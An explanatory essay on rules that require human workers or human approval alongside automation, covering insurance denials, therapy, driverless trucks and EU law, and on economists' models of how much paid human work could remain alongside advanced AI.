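Laws, licences, insurers and contracts sometimes require a human to do or approve work, so even customers who don't care whether a person did it have to pay for one. People can keep this work after a machine becomes able to do it, because the requirement stays until somebody changes it.

### How a rule keeps a person in the job

A licence restricts who may sell a service, so a company can't offer it without hiring licence holders. A signature requirement is less restrictive, because software may do all the work if a named person approves the result, as an engineer does by sealing bridge plans.

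A ban on automated decisions lets software prepare a case but leaves the decision to a person. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as being denied a loan, with exceptions for contracts, consent and national laws. Staffing rules, like those for cockpits and freight trains, require somebody to be present even when there is nothing to do.

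Insurers can give businesses a reason to leave work with people even where no law requires it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A business whose policy contains one has to bear that risk itself.

Courts also want someone to hold responsible, and software has no money, licence or liberty to lose. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to the use of AI, but held that lawyers must check what they file. An American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that cannot be imposed on software or the company behind it.

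### Therapy, insurance and the EU's AI Act

| Rule | What it reserves for a person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of "high-risk" systems, with the power to override or stop them | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Illinois therapy act | Therapy, including all therapeutic conversation | In force since August 2025 |
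| California insurance law | Any denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona insurance law | Review of each denial on medical grounds | In force since July 2026 |
| Washington and Iowa insurance laws | The final decision to deny care | In force since June and July 2026 |
| Colorado, Georgia and Utah insurance laws | Review of denials | In force from January 2027 |
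| Colorado truck bill | Monitoring an automated truck from inside it | Vetoed in 2026, like a similar bill in 2025 |
| California truck permits | Sitting behind the wheel during tests | In force, with a lawsuit pending against the underlying rules |

Illinois has the strictest of these laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take "full responsibility" for it. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

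The act covers conversations in a "clinical or professional setting" and exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it seems not to cover a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist. Clients who confide in such a chatbot instead of booking an appointment cost therapists as much income as clients who switch to an AI therapist, so barring AI therapists doesn't guarantee that human therapists will keep their clients.

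The insurance laws concern "medical necessity", an insurer's judgement of whether a patient needs a treatment. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) does not allow software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a doctor or another qualified professional. Anyone on the insurer's staff may approve a request. A denial sent to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible.

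Other states have copied this asymmetry between approvals and refusals. Georgia's law lets insurers use AI to automate prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before treatment, but requires a licensed provider to approve any refusal, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The laws treat the two differently because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal harms a patient who had no say in choosing the software. Since the laws reserve only refusals for humans, insurers need fewer doctors as software approves more requests by itself.

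According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and more than a dozen now have such laws. Their wording varies considerably. Washington allows only licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds. Iowa forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, a requirement they might meet with a very brief human review.

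The EU's AI Act is broader, but its main rules for people overseeing AI don't apply yet. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them automatically, and override or stop them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

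### Drivers in driverless trucks

A driver's pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck. Requiring a driver in every automated truck therefore removes most of the reason to buy one, although a driver who could rest on the way might cover longer distances. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told Colorado's legislators that their bill to require a driver would in effect prohibit autonomous trucking in the state. That is probably right, and such a rule would protect drivers' jobs by preventing autonomous trucking.

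The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would have required a licensed driver on board to watch the system and intervene, with fines starting at $1,000 and doubling with each offence. The bill passed with wide support from both parties, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it because it could keep safer technology off the roads, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed similar bills in 2023 and 2024. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*, which opposes these rules, notes that no state had enacted such a ban and that about three dozen explicitly allow driverless trucks.

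Unions have had more success at blocking laws that would permit automation. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that labour groups helped stall bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states.

The dispute over whether trucks need a human driver is least settled in California. On 28 April 2026 the state's motor vehicle department lifted its ban on testing automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds, and in August it gave the first permits to the companies Aurora and Kodiak. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The truck drivers' union had sued on 5 August to overturn the rules. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the department avoided a required economic study by using a procedure for minor changes, and that it claimed driverless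 trucks would eliminate no jobs. The union also cites a poll in which four in five voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck.

Xavier Becerra, who promised to reverse the rules if elected, won the race for governor on 3 November (Kuang, 2026, *It’s official*). The US transport department's September strategy also includes plans for federal rules on driverless trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

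### The case for and against requiring a person

Supporters of reserving decisions for humans want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. They also worry that a faulty program will repeat the same mistake in every case it processes, while a careless official harms only the people whose cases he or she handles.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. A later state review found that 85 percent of about 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,600 in which a person had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap isn't a clean measure of what people contributed, but the figures suggest that they caught many errors and still let many through.

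Some supporters think humans should make certain judgements even if software makes them more accurately. The office of Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's insurance law, combines this moral view with a factual claim. Its statement argues that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand" a patient's history. Software that reads the whole record could overcome that objection, but not the belief that a sick person is owed a decision by someone who knows what illness is.

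Opponents object to the cost of these rules and to the interests of the groups that ask for them. According to the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), the association introduced the state's insurance law to protect "physicians and patients". Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) quotes a description of the Illinois act as "protecting the jobs" of the state's therapists, an aim missing from the act's statement of purpose. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the California lawsuit obstruction. An interested party can still be right about safety, but it may want to keep a rule meant to prevent errors even after the errors stop, because its members would lose work without the rule.

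### Do human reviewers improve decisions?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. A reviewer who helps today may therefore make results worse after the software improves. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and lawmakers may care more about rare disasters.

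People seem to both follow and overrule software when they shouldn't. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did better, but a rule that requires "a judge" doesn't select for them.

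A result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there screen reports of child neglect with the help of a risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that a fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, and that staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. Staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

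### Real authority and empty signatures

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up routine claims and that the patients had already been treated.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, enough work for nearly 150 doctors over the same two months. As with Medicare's rule for scans, the number of jobs depends on how long each review takes.

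Arizona already required a medical director to sign each refusal of prior authorisation. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* also requires the director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still give its doctors more cases than they can properly consider.

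Such wording can also weaken as a bill moves through a legislature. In April 2026, a California bill sponsored by the nurses' union, covering AI that advises clinicians, required employers to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving decisions based on the software (Medical Board of California, 2026). By July, the board was describing a version that required employers only to take "reasonable steps" so that the professional "retains the ability" to do so. Under the later wording, an employer might comply even if a nurse was allowed to disagree but never had time to.

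European law is stricter, on paper, about token human review. Under official guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, token reviews don't count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender's staff formally decide.

To have real authority, a reviewer needs time, information that doesn't come from the software, and freedom to refuse without a penalty. Planting errors is a better test of reviewers than measuring how often they disagree with the software, because a disagreement rate near zero could mean excellent software or inattentive people. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to test whether screeners notice, and an insurer could mix deliberately wrong denials into a doctor's queue.

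### Someone to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave a darker explanation for keeping a person in an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the system and its makers much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When the autopilot disconnected, pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had to take over, and they received much of the public blame.

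A person supervising an automated system can be held criminally liable when it fails, as happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

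Vasquez was at fault, so this was not simply scapegoating. But it is hard to keep watching a machine that almost never needs help, and the truck bills would give thousands of drivers that task for hours at a time. Elish's cases can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly, but they suggest that a company might accept a rule requiring human approval because a quick approval costs little and gives the company someone to blame.

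### Checking as the scarce human task

If AI does most of the work, checking it could become the main job left for people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result hardly changes because it depends on human time and experience. Machines can then do more and more work that is too expensive for people to check, and income moves towards those who can certify the output or insure it against failure.

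Liability protects human checkers' jobs only while errors are common or very expensive, whereas a legal mandate protects them however good the software gets. Suppose a check costs $60 and catches every mistake, and each mistake costs the company $2,000. Checking saves money if more than 3 percent of results are wrong. If the software improves until 1 percent are wrong, an unchecked result costs $20 on average and the company dismisses its checkers. If a court then raises the cost of a mistake to $10,000, the average loss rises to $100 and checking saves money again.

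Much of the harm may also fall on other people. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to release unchecked work because it is profitable, while the hidden errors accumulate outside the company. They regard the current practice of having a person oversee the machine as unstable for two further reasons. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating those tasks reduces the supply of future checkers. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them.

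This is a theory, and its central assumption about the cost of checking is open to question. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That is a good objection to one language model reviewing another, but a much weaker one to a program that tests a mathematical proof by fixed rules. Falling pay rates for correcting machine translations are also a bad sign for human checkers.

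### Filling station attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, mainly on grounds of fire safety. Self-service pumps spread through most of the rest of the United States in the 1970s without the expected fires, but Oregon kept its ban until 2023 and New Jersey still has one. These laws preserved a fairly large occupation for half a century after it became unnecessary, far longer than the weight rule protected flight engineers.

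The rules requiring petrol station attendants lasted because they did little harm. Economists have put the cost at a few cents a gallon, and since every station had to pay for attendants, none could undercut the others by going without them. Many drivers also like the service: in a 2022 Rutgers poll, 73 percent of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. A rule that raised the cost of all trucking, or kept safer trucks off the road, would face more opposition.

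Exceptions weakened Oregon's ban on self-service petrol before the legislature ended it. The state allowed self-service in thinly populated counties, at first only at night, and then temporarily suspended the ban everywhere during the pandemic and again during heat waves. Stations were short of staff, and drivers managed well without attendants. The 2023 law lets people across the state pump their own petrol, but stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at both kinds. If driverless trucks prove safe in the states that allow them, they could similarly weaken the case for requiring a driver.

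The attendants' pay stayed low throughout. Unlike Venice, which restricts who can become a gondolier, New Jersey lets almost any adult become an attendant, so the rule raised the number of jobs without limiting the supply of workers.

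## How much human work could remain alongside advanced AI

In most of these histories, people kept their jobs because the machine left some tasks undone. Advanced AI would leave hardly any. People would then find paid work only if employers or customers had some other reason to hire them, and economists disagree about how much people could earn from such work.

### Susskind's three limits

Daniel Susskind asks what work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits that would leave people something to do, but has doubts about each.

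| Limit on automation | Why people would still work | Susskind's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Using people for some tasks frees machines for others | The remaining tasks may be too few to support decent wages |
| Preference | Customers value a human process as well as the result | Tastes change, and a much better result can outweigh them |
| Morality | People believe a human ought to make certain decisions | The belief may weaken if machines decide much better |

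Customers may prefer a human process because they find it beautiful, admire the achievement, or want empathy. Susskind thinks software can already recognise people's feelings well but cannot share them unless it becomes conscious. Someone who is dying may want company that shares their feelings. Yet he doubts that many people would insist on a human doctor if software's diagnoses became far better. He also suggests that listeners might one day admire music because a machine wrote it.

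As with decisions to refuse medical care, the moral limit on automation is firmest where people's belief that a human should do the work doesn't depend on results. They may think, for example, that a court owes a defendant the judgement of another human being. Susskind expects even those people to question their view as machines improve.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

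Suppose an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or make 20 home-care visits in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in visits. If the person makes one visit, the AI system can use the three minutes it saves to write five more reports. Total output is higher than if the person did nothing, so there is some wage at which hiring the person makes sense.

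If an AI system can do in three minutes what a person does in an hour, the person's hourly wage cannot exceed the cost of three minutes of the system's time, because otherwise the employer would use the system instead. If the system costs $400 an hour to run, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If that cost falls to $40, the person can earn at most $2 an hour. The person still has work, but the pay may not cover rent and food.

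In one of Susskind's models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages reach zero. In some other economists' models, wages can keep rising, but this depends on the economy continually creating new tasks that suit people.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, treats advanced AI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. It starts from the textbook formula in which output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If a is 0.6, ten times as many workers with the same buildings, machines and technology would cut the wage by about 60 percent.

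Barnett thinks new technology and investment could offset this for many years, because AI would speed up both. But he argues that technology can't improve forever, since productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would stay scarce, AI systems would compete for them, and wages might no longer buy enough food to live on. He guesses that the chance of wages falling that low is about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 within a century. He doesn't predict starvation, since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

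### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, examines an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Each piece of work uses some computing capacity, which keeps growing while the number of people does not. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and doing science. He calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

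In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, meaning work whose shortage would hold back growth. If only people maintained the power grid, for example, a shortage of maintenance would hold the whole economy back as everything else grew, until it became worth using a great deal of computing capacity to do more maintenance. Comparative advantage can't keep such work for people alone. A shortage of theatre or hotel staff would not hold growth back in the same way, so automating their work may never be worthwhile. Much of today's work could therefore remain with people because computing capacity is more valuable elsewhere.

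People could still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and they would earn the value of the computing capacity they saved. People in supplementary work would earn less than the cost of replacing them with computers, since companies would otherwise replace them. Wages would therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

Restrepo gives figures of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, so computing capacity would have to double more than 16 times to match them. But wages depend on how much computing it takes to do a job, which may be much less than it takes to imitate a whole brain.

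Restrepo argues that total pay would be no lower than before advanced AI, because a group of workers could always withdraw and produce things the old way. This conflicts with Barnett's forecast because workers who withdrew would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his result can fail in that case, but shows that wages and income from land would still rise combined, which would not help a worker who owns no land.

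Restrepo's model assumes that computers can eventually do physical work too. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes that assumption because tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects, have been very hard for machines. If computers could never do some essential physical task, workers would keep a fixed share of income, which is one half in Bara's illustration. If the task could be automated but required a very large amount of computing, the share would fall to zero once there was enough computing capacity, after about 92 years with the numbers Bara chose.

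### What richer people buy

Ozimek and Imas base their arguments on consumer demand rather than computing capacity. Ozimek thinks human service is a "normal good", meaning people buy more of it as their incomes rise. If AI makes a country much richer and the government spreads the income around, people will spend more on restaurants, personal trainers and handmade goods. He concedes that these jobs may pay less than workers would accept, so he proposes a wage subsidy. The subsidy would raise pay and encourage hiring, but only if employers still want some human labour.

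Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where customers are paying partly for the person doing the work, including nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. He relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. If that continues, cheap machine-made goods will leave people with more money, and they will spend much of it on services where they want a person.

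American spending already follows this pattern. In a 2022 survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for things like eating out, entertainment and education. The relational sector employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. A preference for human workers would probably protect fewer jobs than that, since many patients and students mainly want to get well or pass an exam. Imas also warns that countries whose economies depend on making goods for richer ones may do much worse.

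### How much of total income would have to go to workers

Average pay equals the share of income spent on human work, times total income, divided by the number of workers. In a country with 100 workers and a total income of $10 million, 60 percent of which goes to workers, average pay is $60,000. Suppose AI then raises total income fivefold, to $50 million.

| Share of income spent on human work | Total pay | Average pay | Change |
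|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $100,000 | Up by two thirds |
| 12% | $6 million | $60,000 | None |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $25,000 | Down 58% |

Workers can lose most of their share of income and still earn more if total income grows enough. If their share starts at 60 percent, the break-even share is 60 percent divided by the factor by which income grows, so it would be 30 percent if income doubled and 6 percent if it rose tenfold.

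An average may not show which workers have lost out. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labour income can shrink because jobs disappear, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. In the 5 percent case, 25 of every 100 workers could earn $100,000 each and the other 75 nothing.

The evidence on the future share is mixed. Imas's 50 million jobs are nearly a third of American employment. If they paid average wages, they would account for about 19 percent of national income, well above the 12 percent in the example. But the economist Philip Trammell uses a narrower comparison in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector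 make up less than 0.6 percent of GDP. If pay for human work fell to that share of income, total income would have to rise a hundredfold before average pay matched today's.

Trammell first shows how a mild taste for human services could keep the share high. In one example, machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most one, and each additional helping of either adds less than the one before. When people have one helping of each, they spend about 9 percent of their money on human services. With five helpings of machine-made goods and one of human services, that rises to 52 percent. With ten, it reaches 99 percent, because another helping of machine-made goods is then worth almost nothing to them.

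Even as people get richer, they probably won't spend nearly all their money on human work such as singing, because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually spend nearly everything on singers, since nobody needs endless horses, cheese and yurts, but people bought new goods such as cars and phones instead. AI could also invent new products, and much of the extra money could go to land, natural resources, lawsuits and weapons.

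The best direct evidence on spending is a study by Joachim Hubmer, which both men cite. He found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce, as Imas's argument requires. Yet labour's share of national income fell as the country got richer, because companies found more uses for machines. Imas accepts that this share may keep falling, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. Those services may be enough to keep average pay up if total income grows several times over, but nobody has measured how large a part of the economy they will be.

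### Small niches and new jobs

Jobs like gondolier and lamplighter employ only a few percent as many people as they once did, so they are a poor precedent for employing most of the population. Imas reasonably replies that factories replaced craftsmen when most households were short of money and a cheap shirt met a pressing need. Once nearly everyone can afford the cheap version, he argues, more of them may pay for a person's work. He adds that teachers and nurses are a much larger group than craftsmen. But Trammell responds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

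Young women found other work after dial telephones arrived because machines couldn't yet type letters or wait on tables. Advanced AI could take the replacement jobs too, and Ozimek accepts that some people might move from one automated career to another. People might still find what Restrepo calls supplementary work, because a shortage of computing could protect new jobs as well as old ones. That protection lasts only while companies have better uses for their limited computing capacity, and the work pays no more than it would cost to replace the worker.

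The preference for human work can also weaken without anyone coming to dislike it. A concert takes an evening, and as other ways to spend the evening improve, fewer people will choose the concert even if it is free. Trammell applies the same reasoning to meals, because a person can eat only so many, and to furniture, because a house holds only so much. Imas replies that people want things that others want but can't have, and that this desire is never satisfied. Rarity can keep prices high, as it does for Swiss watches, but it doesn't require many workers.

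### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to warn about the future of workers. But many earlier inventions had increased the demand for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one within three years. Goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, though, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

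Tractors and motor vehicles could do nearly everything a working horse did, and demand for horses collapsed. The United States had 25 million horses, mules and donkeys in 1920 and 3 million in 1960, according to the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). Most horses now work in sport, recreation or therapy. The number of horses has since risen to 6.65 million, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, about a quarter of the 1920 figure.

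Horses lost their farm work to tractors despite having a comparative advantage in some tasks. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and using it for one acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer gets rid of the horse.

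Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* gives several reasons why AI may not replace human workers the way engines replaced horses. An engine beats a horse by a similar margin at every task, but AI may be a thousand times better than people at programming and only twice as good at economics, so people and AI have more to gain from dividing the work. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the profits on things other people make.

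Readers of the essay objected that the uneven advantage doesn't help much if companies can copy AI systems cheaply. Raising and educating a worker takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI system takes minutes. A person who needs food and housing could then cost too much to employ for any task, just as the horse did. Tabarrok's point about technology also depends on AI systems not being able to use technology better than people can.

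Ownership is the best of these replies, because a person with enough shares doesn't need a wage. The comparison with horses is therefore misleading about income, but less so about work, since owners may spend their money on AI services instead of human labor. Ownership also helps only people who have assets or whose government shares the profits.

### The labour market in 2026

So far AI has not caused a general loss of jobs in the United States. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith reports that the employment rate of people in their prime working years was still close to its record high in September, despite tariffs and a war that should have reduced it. Software developers also made up a near-record share of the labour force, even though AI was writing more and more of their code. Smith thinks they have taken on new tasks, such as deciding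 what the software should do and checking the results.

The overall employment rate can hide losses in particular groups. The prime-age rate covers people aged 25 to 54, so it leaves out most recent graduates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. This resembles what happened to young telephone operators. Translators of all ages have lost work too.

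These figures can't settle the argument about advanced AI, because they describe a period when AI does only part of most jobs, just as ATMs did only part of a teller's job.

### Influence without economic importance

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that once AI can do everything, "we would not be missed". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society because they are no longer needed, without any AI system seizing power. Governments need people to pay taxes, run public services and serve in the army, and companies need them as workers and customers, so both have reasons to look after people beyond what the law requires. Those reasons would weaken if AI systems did the work and produced the tax revenue.

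The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that depended less on people could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and a government that depended less on its citizens would have less reason to resist. This could undermine optimistic forecasts. Ozimek calls sharing the gains from AI a political challenge, not an economic one, but people without bargaining power would find it harder to secure a share through politics.

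People can have political influence without being economically important. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. But workers pay much of the cost of pensions and staff the courts and election offices that make those votes count. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison to a heavily automated economy, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Several Gulf states provide generous benefits but allow little political participation, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people's influence, though Norway still needs its workers.

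Symbolic jobs would offer much less protection than necessary ones. The elevator strike of 1945 stopped much of New York because the city needed the strikers. A strike by the keeper of Boston Light after 1998 would have had no such effect, because the lamp worked without her. The British monarch still has to approve every Act of Parliament but has in practice lost the power to refuse, which no monarch has done since 1708.

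A role gives its holder influence if refusing to do it changes what happens. Judges, elected officials and reviewers with enough time and authority to overrule a machine could keep that influence, and laws could reserve such decisions for people. But there would be few of these roles, and they would not give everyone else the leverage that workers get from being able to stop working.
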